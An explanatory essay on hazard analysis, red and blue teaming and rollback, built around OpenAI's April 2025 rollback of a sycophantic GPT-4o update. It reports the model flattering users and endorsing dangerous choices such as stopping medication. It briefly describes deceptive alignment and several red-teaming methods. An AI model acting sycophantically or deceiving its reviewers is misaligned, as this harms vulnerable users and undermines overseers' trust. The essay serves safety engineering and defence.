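# Hazard analysis, red and blue teams, and rollback in the deployment of AI systems

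## A faulty ChatGPT update and three ways to limit harm

An organisation that releases an AI system to the public can limit harm in three main ways. It can work out beforehand how harm could arise, which engineers call hazard analysis. It can have a red team attack the system and a blue team defend it. And it can prepare a rollback, a way of returning to an earlier version when something goes wrong. All three are older than modern AI. Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering, red and blue teams come from military exercises and computer security, and rollback comes from the everyday running of software.

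In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI rolled it back within days and then described its own mistakes in some detail. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Some of the answers were comic and others were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reports of ChatGPT praising a joke business plan, endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication and telling another user that he or she was a messenger from God. These are users' own reports, so they show what kind of answer the model could give but very little about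 how often it gave one.

### What an update consists of

Users interact with an AI system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. An update can change any part of the system. The weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. A developer changes them by further training, which can affect the model's answers on any subject. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before each conversation. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. Tools are functions the model can call, such as web search or an image generator.

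Seemingly harmless changes to settings can also affect users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and accidentally lowered another setting, which it restored on 4 February. These changes gave users a different product even though the model's weights stayed the same.

The April update changed both the weights and the system prompt, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). The difference matters for rollback because an operator can rewrite a prompt overnight, but a behavior trained into the weights stays until the operator replaces them.

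### How the faulty version passed its checks

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the kind of answer that scored well. How much each signal counts therefore affects how the model behaves. For the April version, OpenAI combined several candidate improvements to the handling of user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

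OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert, who does not work at OpenAI, describes the failure more generally, saying that training with several rewards increases whichever is easiest to increase. Since OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then merges them, only the checks on the merged model could have revealed this kind of fault.

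OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations put the model through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI reports no failures in these evaluations, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy. The third check was a small A/B test, in which a few users get the new version and the company compares their reactions and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. In the least formal check, which the company calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked with the model at length, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

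The update had good scores and a favourable trial, but some testers were uneasy about it in a way they could not quantify. The company launched it. A week later, the company said that this had been the wrong decision and that the testers had been noticing something its metrics missed.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The newspaper reports that the winning candidate was called HH inside the company and that users in the trial were more likely to return to it daily. Before the release, it adds, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, opened a discussion channel specifically about HH's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style.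 If the employees are right, the company recognised the danger and released the update anyway, whereas OpenAI's account implies that it failed to recognise the danger. Some of the employees spoke anonymously and OpenAI had an interest in the milder account, so it remains unclear which is correct.

Lambert is fairly forgiving about the decision. He thinks a company at this stage looks at perhaps hundreds of signals, and that engineers, whose whole skill is improving measurable scores, will naturally discount a gut feeling. He also rejects the suspicion, which he says is common among people he respects, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

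### From rollout to rollback

The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from the running log in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Day in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete. The release notes promise a more intuitive GPT-4o. |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watch early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday they are sure that the behaviour is wrong, and late that night they change the system prompt. |
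| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version back. Paying users follow during the day. |

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the Sunday night change. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee publicly blamed the old prompt. The company later said that the phrase about the vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was only a stopgap until the rollback was done. For about a day, people outside the company had believed the wrong explanation, partly because of the employee's statement.

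The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. By Lambert's count, the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. That is quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback could not undo any harm already caused by the answers they received over the weekend.

The earlier version was also flawed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. They do not attribute the cases to HH in particular, and at least one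 of the fatal cases involved conversations that began before HH existed. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers when users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality faults, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, improve its offline tests and trials, and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. In some cases it would first offer a new version to volunteers in an "alpha"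 phase. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little in advance about the April update because it expected the change to be minor.

Outsiders can check little of this. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification, and it asked who had approved the April release. The promise about limitations is the easiest to check, and OpenAI's record on it is mixed. Its release note for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice feature lists known faults, including stray sounds resembling advertisements, while its February 2026 note for GPT-5.2 Instant lists only improvements.

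### The three approaches, applied to April

Safety engineers start from losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as injury to a user. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In April the hazard was a chatbot that endorsed whatever the user proposed. This was probably harmless for someone with a silly business plan, but it could end in a loss for someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI could not control which users were in which position that weekend, but it did control the state of its own system, so the analysis concentrates on that.

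OpenAI had most of what it needed for a hazard analysis. The Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance. But no one had made sycophancy grounds for blocking a release, so this knowledge had no effect on the launch. Advocates of hazard analysis say their methods exist to connect known risks to release decisions. One such method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), treats a decision such as "release" as something that can itself be unsafe.

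A red team is a group of people who attack or provoke a system to find its failures. OpenAI uses red teams for its most capable new models and for risky new products, and its safety tests that can block a launch also focused mainly on malicious users. The fault in April involved ordinary users who asked about their lives, not attackers, and training had rewarded the kind of answer such users like. A red team could still have found the fault if its members had been asked to play people in distress instead of criminals.

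The blue team builds and runs the defences, watches the live system and responds to failures. The staff who spent that weekend reading feedback were in effect doing blue-team work. They were quick, but users were already complaining loudly in public. The company barely monitored for less visible harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Automated monitoring can work faster on the problems it covers. In early June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

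Rollback means returning a live system to an earlier version or configuration. In April, rollback limited the harm but did not prevent it, because it could begin only after users had encountered the fault.

Each of these measures is a safeguard, meaning something that prevents, detects or limits harm. When an organisation uses several safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss, each one is a layer. One layer, hands-on testing, did work in April. The testers noticed the problem, but the people who decided on the release overrode them.

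### Where the advocates part

Few people in this field argue for relying on a single safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase "defence in depth" for layering several interventions to avoid depending too heavily on any one. Developers take a similar view. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's plan for a series of defensive layers against misuse. People disagree about where the effort should go and what counts as evidence that a deployment is safe.

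People who favour analysis take as evidence an argument that lists the hazards and shows how the organisation controls each one. They say that a test covers only what somebody thought to test, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. But it is hard to decide which hazards to list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use), says it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of the most advanced models should identify. Some definitions in use count only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The paper also asks whether goal misspecification, where training pushes a system towards something other than what its makers want, is a hazard in its own right or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. The April update was a case of goal misspecification without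 scheming, and an analysis confined to catastrophes might well have left it out.

Red teamers want a demonstration that safeguards work. In the passages the review quotes, Anthropic commits to using red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The reviewers objected that the policy set no figure for how well the safeguards had to perform. Even with a figure, the demonstration would cover only the attacks the team tried.

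Others put more trust in live use, releasing an update to a small group first and keeping a quick rollback ready. OpenAI leans this way for subtle faults of tone and style, which it says real-world use helps it spot. The April trial weakens their case, because a small group did try the new version first and liked it. The trial measured users' approval, which the training had already overemphasized. This approach also depends on rollback working. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that red teams test the update and rollback machinery as well as the model, since the pipeline that delivers new versions can be a single point of failure.

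## Two schools of hazard analysis

Engineers disagree about how to look for hazards. The older school takes a system apart and lists the ways each part can fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, leads a rival school. She holds that many accidents happen while every part works as designed, because of how the parts and the people in charge of them interact. The worked examples below apply both schools to a chat-model update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, since each school finds something in it that the other tends to miss. The examples follow the outline of the April 2025 case, but the ratings, hazards and requirements are hypothetical and do not come from OpenAI.

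### Listing failures part by part

The older school's best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. The US armed forces set out a procedure for it in 1949. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, civil aviation followed later in that decade, and Ford took it up in the 1970s after the scandal over its Pinto car. FMEA's inventors had hardware in mind, such as seals, valves and switches.

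The analyst lists the parts of the system and what each one is for. For each part, the analyst records how it could stop doing its job (the failure mode), what would cause that, how it would affect the rest of the system, and how anyone would notice. The analyst then rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how likely the failure is), and detection (how hard the failure is to catch). *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies the method to fairness in online exams, uses a detection scale on which 1 means that detection is almost certain and 10 that it is almost impossible. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, which lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

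A chat-model update also has parts, including the reward signals, training data, system prompt, memory feature and filters. A row for one reward signal might look like this, using the rating terms from the same scales.

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Part | Reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Function | Teach the model which answers users find helpful |
| Failure mode | The signal rewards agreement even when the user is wrong or in danger |
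| Cause | People tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up |
| Effect | The model endorses harmful decisions, such as stopping medication |
| Severity | 9 (serious) |
| Occurrence | 6 (medium) |
| Detection | 7 (slight chance of detection) |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 6 × 7 = 378 |
| Action | Add a sycophancy test that can block a release |

If the new test is good enough to bring the detection rating down to 3, the number falls to 162.

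The row is useful even before anyone multiplies its ratings, because it links the known appeal of agreeable answers to one part of the system and to a test that somebody has to build.

### What is wrong with the risk number

Multiplying the ratings is much harder to defend. A failure rated 10 × 2 × 5 might be a model that very rarely persuades someone to stop a treatment they need to stay alive. One rated 5 × 4 × 5 might be a model that now and then wastes a user's afternoon with wrong software instructions. Both score 100, so a team that goes by the score has no reason to fix the lethal one first. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* includes such ties among the method's familiar faults, along with the equal weight given to all three ratings. Twelve different sets of ratings produce a score of 100, including 1 × 10 × 10, a failure that happens constantly and that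 nobody can detect but that has no effect. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three ratings, so a long worksheet is bound to contain ties.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* attributes the underlying error to the ratings being ordinal, which means they show the order of things but not how far apart they are. If a doctor scores a patient's improvement from 1 to 5, a 4 is better than a 2 but does not mean twice the improvement. Arithmetic on such scores has no definite meaning, and multiplying three of them makes the problem worse.

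Teams can also disagree about what the detection rating measures. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation* defines detection as the chance of missing a failure before it occurs, while *Online exams* defines it as the chance of noticing the failure when it occurs. The fault in the April update was hard to catch before release but easy to notice by the weekend, when users were complaining in public. A team rating detection before release might rate it 7, and a team rating it afterwards might rate it 3. The second team would get 162 without building anything, the same score the first team would get by building the sycophancy test.

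The car industry's joint handbook of 2019 replaced the risk number with an "action priority", which rates how urgently a team needs to act. Teams still have to judge how many failure modes to list. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, reports that published analyses of radiosurgery list between 86 and 409 failure modes. It also found that some groups act on the top 5 per cent of their list and others on every entry, most likely because they have different amounts of time and money.

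### Fault trees and bow-ties

FMEA starts from one failure and works forward to its effects, while a fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962 for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what would have to be true for it to happen, and repeats the question for each answer. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one is enough.

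For the chat update, the top event might be "a flattering version stays live for more than a day". An AND gate below it joins three conditions: the new version has the fault, the checks before release let it through, and nobody reverses the release within a day. The second condition has an OR gate below it, since the fault could get through because no test covers it or because managers overrule the people who noticed it. Blocking any one of the three conditions prevents the top event. Engineers often multiply the probabilities below an AND gate, which is valid only if the conditions are independent.

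A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards appear as barriers on the lines between them. In the chat example, the event is "a flattering version goes live". The sycophancy test and hands-on testing are on the left, and monitoring and rollback are on the right. The diagram makes it easy to see if one side is bare. A company that relied on quick rollback would have a full right side and almost nothing on the left, so faults would reach at least some users.

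### Early uses on AI

The first attempts to apply these methods to AI came before chatbots were in wide use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) built FMEA into a procedure for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. The researchers knew of no earlier use of FMEA on the ethical risks of AI products at production scale. Auditors start the worksheet early, use it to decide which tests to run, and update it with the results. The researchers tried the procedure on two invented clients. One wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead. The other wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The booth looked harmless at first, but the analysis showed that it would tend to leave out people with autism and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

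OpenAI used hazard analysis on Codex, its early code-writing model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, describes the main findings and cites Leveson on risk factors. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) gives the full method. Its worksheet resembles an FMEA, with columns for each hazard's source, triggers, effects, controls, and how to verify the controls. Instead of using the risk number, the team rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), then used a table to turn the pair into a decision. A 2B, for example, meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". The team gave a 2B to the hazard that Codex would write code with built-in bias, such as software that assumes there are only two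 genders. After the planned controls, the rating was 2C, which upper management could decide to accept.

The probabilities depended on what Codex could do, so the team measured that first. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables reasonably well but struggled with four or more, so the team gave the lowest probability, E, to the hazard of someone using it to build an aerospace or weapons system. Later models passed that limit long ago, and the rating would have to change for them. The team had foreseen this and listed continuous evaluation of the model as the check on that hazard.

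The standard severity definitions did not fit language models, so Khlaaf and colleagues also wrote a new list of losses. One is a model persuading a user to do harm, for instance by "affirming or suggesting violent pathological behavior in a therapy setting". Another includes feeding addictive behaviours. Three years before the flattering update, people working at OpenAI had written down losses very close to the ones users later reported, but the list alone could not stop a release.

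More recent work keeps the worksheet but applies it to more kinds of failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contains a sample entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to trick the people who review its answers and later takes harmful actions. The entry rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. It is hard to see how anyone could check the occurrence rating. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes "AI-FMEA", which covers failures that start in data, models, tools, human procedures or governance. Its organisational causes include unclear escalation paths and weak change control.

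### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson objects that a list of failures, however wide, leaves out accidents in which nothing fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the practical guide to her method, gives examples. The software on the Mars Polar Lander had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs registered touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, and the programmers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor. The software therefore treated the false signals as touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their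 engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

In both stories every component did what its specification required, so a search for broken parts would have found none. Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the assumptions behind analyzing a system part by part. The approach works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can study one pair at a time.

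The April update broke most of these assumptions. Its combined changes weakened the main reward signal. There was also a feedback loop, since users' ratings trained the model and the model's answers shaped the next ratings. FMEA makes such a fault easy to miss because the analyst usually assumes one failure at a time, with every other input at its normal value. Someone filling in the row for the thumbs-up signal would therefore assume that the main reward signal was working normally, when the update had weakened it.

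Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, a controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses each command using a process model, which is its current picture of the state of things. Accidents happen when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits, often because that picture is wrong. STPA applies this idea before an accident happens and has four steps.

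### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In step one, the analysts ask stakeholders what they value and turn each answer into a loss to prevent. For the chat service, three losses are enough: a person dies or suffers physical or psychological injury, strangers obtain users' private data, and users lose a service they depend on.

The hazards come next. They must be states that the system's operators can control, so the distressed user is not one of them. The example uses these three:

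- Harmful agreement: the service endorses users' dangerous plans or false beliefs.
- Data exposure: the service reveals private data to strangers.
- Interruption: the service stops, or works erratically, while people rely on it.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to name a component at this stage. "The reward signal is faulty", for example, describes a cause, and recording it as the hazard would limit the search to that cause from the start. They also ban the word "unsafe" from descriptions of hazards, because the analyst has to spell out what that means.

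Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, such as that the service must not endorse dangerous plans. In case prevention fails, they add a second constraint that the company must detect any such endorsement and limit the number of people affected. Rollback is meant to satisfy this second constraint.

In step two the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. In this one, the release managers at the top decide which version users get. They can release a version, extend it to more users, change the system prompt, or roll back. The engineers on call carry out their commands with deployment software. The live service is below the engineers and consists of the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters, the memory and the tools.

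Users are harder to place because they control the service by giving it instructions, but its answers also affect what they do next. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process. In this example, the users are below the live service, with arrows in both directions between them.

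Feedback runs upward from there. Thumbs-up ratings and usage figures go to the training team and the release managers. Complaints go to support staff or appear on social media. Monitoring software scans conversations and alerts the engineers on call. People who test new versions by hand report their findings to the release managers.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose faults, and they name several. Some controllers lack the feedback they need. The release managers in the example see ratings and usage, which measure approval, but nothing that measures harm. Others get feedback but cannot act on it, such as engineers who receive an alarm at night and have no authority to roll back. Several controllers may also give conflicting commands to the same process. For example, one team could rewrite the system prompt to suit the new version while another was restoring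 the old version.

### Four ways to get a rollback wrong

In step three, the analyst identifies the circumstances in which each command in the diagram would create a hazard. The controller can fail to give the command, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or apply it for too short or too long a time. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete".

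A full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, how the command goes wrong, the command itself, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter most, because nobody would build a rollback function that was always dangerous. The analyst therefore has to specify when it is unsafe for the managers to roll back. These circumstances must be the actual ones, whatever the managers believe. The analyst considers the managers' mistaken beliefs in step four.

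| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | The release managers do not roll back while the live version is endorsing dangerous plans. | Harmful agreement | Monitoring: measure harmful agreement directly and fix a trigger for rollback. |
| Harmful when given | The release managers roll back to a version that has the same fault, or a security hole that the new version had closed. | Harmful agreement, data exposure | Rehearsal: test every version kept for rollback and record its known faults. |
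| Badly timed | The release managers roll back hours after the trigger, while they look for someone senior to approve it. | Harmful agreement | Authority: let the lead engineer on call order a rollback alone, at any hour. |
| Too short or too long | The release managers stop the rollback while some users still have the faulty version, or stay on the old version after a safe repair is ready. | Harmful agreement, data exposure | Monitoring: check which version each group of users receives, and set the condition for moving forward again. |

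To meet the requirement for a missing rollback, the company needs a measure of harmful agreement that does not depend on users' approval. It could, for example, send the live service a fixed set of test conversations each hour, in which a pretend user proposes to stop taking medication, and count the answers that go along with the idea. It also needs a trigger, a count at which managers must roll back. Without a trigger, managers can weigh a worrying count against the good signals. The analysis does not supply this number. The handbook's examples mark unknown numbers as "TBD" (to be determined), which at least shows that a decision is still needed.

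Rolling back does harm when the earlier version is no better. Leveson and Thomas point out that a command with a setting can also be wrong by being too weak or too strong. For a rollback, the setting is how far back to go. Going back one version may keep the fault, while going back to last year's version may lose a year of security repairs. The version OpenAI restored in April was itself flawed, which is why the choice needs work in advance. A team that has already tested its fallback versions can choose between them quickly when something goes wrong.

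In this example, timing depends mostly on who has the authority to roll back. The engineers on call get the first alarm, and each approval they must wait for exposes more people to the faulty version. Order matters too, because restoring the old weights while the new system prompt is still in place creates a combination that nobody has tested. A rollback can also come too early and interrupt service if too few servers are ready with the old version.

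The fourth way applies only to commands that continue over time. Switching off a lamp is instantaneous, but OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours and reached free users before paying ones. The service ran two versions during that time, and declaring the rollback finished halfway through would have left paying customers with the worse one. The opposite mistake is to assume that staying on the old version is safe. It lacks the update's other improvements, including any security fixes.

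Someone will usually object that a particular entry cannot lead to harm because a safeguard would catch it. Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry anyway, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may be broken or too weak. Also, no one would deliberately design a company not to roll back just because it had good filters.

### Why the command would go wrong

In step four, the analysts explain how each unsafe control action could occur. Each explanation, called a loss scenario, must show how the causes connect. Leveson and Thomas warn that a list of single causes would amount to another FMEA.

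In one possible scenario for the missing rollback, the new version endorses users' dangerous plans, but the release managers do not roll it back because they believe that users are content. They base this belief on ratings and daily use, which have gone up because the model agrees with people. All the figures the managers see are accurate. The handbook gives a similar example from aviation, in which a wheel-speed sensor reads zero because the brakes have locked the wheels, although the aircraft is still sliding. The fix is to add a different kind of feedback, since a more precise rating system would still mislead the managers.

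Other scenarios lead to the same missing command. The managers may have correct information but follow a bad rule, such as one that allows only measured results, and not a tester's unease, to stop a release. Two managers may each assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The people worst affected may not complain, because a user whom the model has convinced that he is a prophet is likely to press thumbs-up. Each scenario needs a different fix, and only the last is a monitoring problem.

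In another group of scenarios, a correct command has no effect. The managers order the rollback in time, but the deployment software skips one region, or the old version cannot read memory files written by the new one. Nobody can find such faults by reasoning alone, which is the main reason to rehearse a rollback on the real system.

To cover security, the analysts must also ask at each point whether an attacker could cause the problem. In the example, an organised group could flood the complaint channels to force a rollback to a version with a vulnerability they know how to exploit. The requirement that engineers may roll back alone at any hour makes this easier. A requirement derived from one unsafe control action can thus contribute to another, so the analysts have to repeat the analysis.

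### What had to change for AI

Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, whose job can be described in a few sentences. The brakes must come on after landing and must not come on during take-off. No one can describe a chat model's job so completely. OpenAI's Model Spec cannot list the right answer to every conversation, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* notes that it can be difficult to trace an AI system's output back to any requirement. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore measured the model before analysing it. STPA copes fairly well at the start, because its hazards describe the whole service and need no specification of the model. It has more trouble at step four, because an engineer can look up the wheel speed stored in a brake controller, but nobody can reliably read off what a language model takes to be true about its user.

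Open-ended use also makes hazard analysis difficult. A maker of medical devices has to state what a device is for, and that statement determines how much care the design needs. *Accountability Gap* notes that only intended use separates a tongue depressor from a Popsicle stick. A general chatbot has no such limit on its use, so its analysts have to choose which users and situations to consider. The paper adopts Leveson's advice to compare the designers' picture of a system with the users' picture. For GPT-4o, that would have meant asking who treats the product as a doctor or a confidant.

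The analysis also goes out of date quickly. A study of a brake stays valid until someone redesigns the brake, but an FMEA row about a reward signal may no longer hold after the next round of training. Machine-learning engineers say "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a model mixes all its training data together and nobody can alter one behaviour in isolation. The table for "roll back" should last longer, since it describes people, permissions and channels, which change less often than the weights.

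STPA needed the least adjustment for human controllers, because Leveson had always treated an air traffic controller or an airline's management in the same way as a machine. She had not provided for machine controllers that learn. Barrett and colleagues wrote AI-specific prompts to help analysts with step four, covering the controller's decision rule, its process model, the process under control, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework covers only a simple control loop in operation, and leaves out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, and systems with no single controller.

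### What each school says to the other

Leveson's school is most critical of the numbers used to estimate how likely a failure is. Probabilities make sense for parts that fail at random, such as seals, but software and people do not fail that way. The maker of one type of aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas report seeing teams on real projects dismiss reasonable scenarios early on as "marginal" or extremely unlikely. The occurrence rating of 6 in the row above is a similar guess. In March 2025 a manager who wanted to ship the update could have argued the rating down to 2, which would have cut the risk number from 378 to 126.

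FMEA users can reply that a company has to rank its problems somehow, and STPA deliberately leaves out likelihood. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the findings by the losses they lead to, which helps when some commands can only delay a flight and others can crash the aircraft. It helps less for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, since almost any fault could contribute to someone's death. A release team with three days available would still have to decide which requirements to meet first, and would again have to guess how likely each problem was.

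Defenders of FMEA can also say that the method has changed. AI-FMEA includes organisational causes and, where several AI agents work together, their collective behaviour. An analyst who knows about the trouble with combined changes can list the merged model as a separate part with its own row. This is a fair answer, but somebody must already suspect the combination. Leveson's categories also depend on imagination, though her side likes to claim that they don't. The four ways to give a command wrongly may be complete, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each would do harm. A team that had never thought about people in crisis would not have written down harmful agreement.

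The two schools disagree most directly about cost. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, with much less time and money. They promote the method themselves, and their handbook supports the claim by citing presentations at STPA workshops. Others who favour STPA are less optimistic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, not value, as what holds it back. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) says that developers of machine-learning products seldom use either FMEA or STPA because the work is slow and depends on scarce experts. The largest AI companies seem to be no exception, since *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that none of them described a structured hazard analysis in any detail.

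One proposal is to have language models do part of the analysis while people check the critical steps. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* sketches this for a modified STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents such a tool and applies STPA to the tool itself, because a program that helps decide whether a system is safe can cause harm if it is wrong. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that checks the model's output, and an on-call engineer who, like the one in the rollback example, can act only on what the feedback shows.

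## Red teams: testing by attack

Both schools of hazard analysis can address a failure only after someone has imagined it. Red teamers doubt that anyone can imagine every failure of a model that will discuss any subject with anybody, so they have skilled people search for failures. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) makes this case from the work of Microsoft's AI red team. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, measures only the kinds of harm that people already recognise. When models became more persuasive, the team built a system that could run scams by voice, using a language model and ordinary speech software, to find out what a swindler could do with such a model.

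### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for its enemy. American planners used the same colours in the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems and report what needed repair. After 2001 the US Army also taught officers to use red teaming to challenge their own side's assumptions. The paper argues that AI companies adopted the practice of attacking systems but mostly left out the questioning of assumptions.

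Anthropic ran one of the first large red-team exercises on language models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in open conversation. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The 38,961 attacks covered twelve models, in three sizes and with four kinds of safety treatment. Models trained on human feedback were harder to provoke at larger sizes, but the other kinds were not.

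In the company's earlier fixed tests, a prompt that showed the model how to be helpful, honest and harmless had looked effective, but it made no significant difference against people trying to get round it. This is some of the most direct evidence for red teaming in the early literature. The exercise also had weaknesses. The researchers did not define "harmful", and about 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Critics later found similar problems elsewhere.

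### How an exercise runs

If a red team had tested the flattering chat update before its release, it would first have had to settle the scope and the threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, how and why. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harm and working backwards. Here the harm might be that a user gives up a treatment he needs, and the person most likely to cause it is the user himself.

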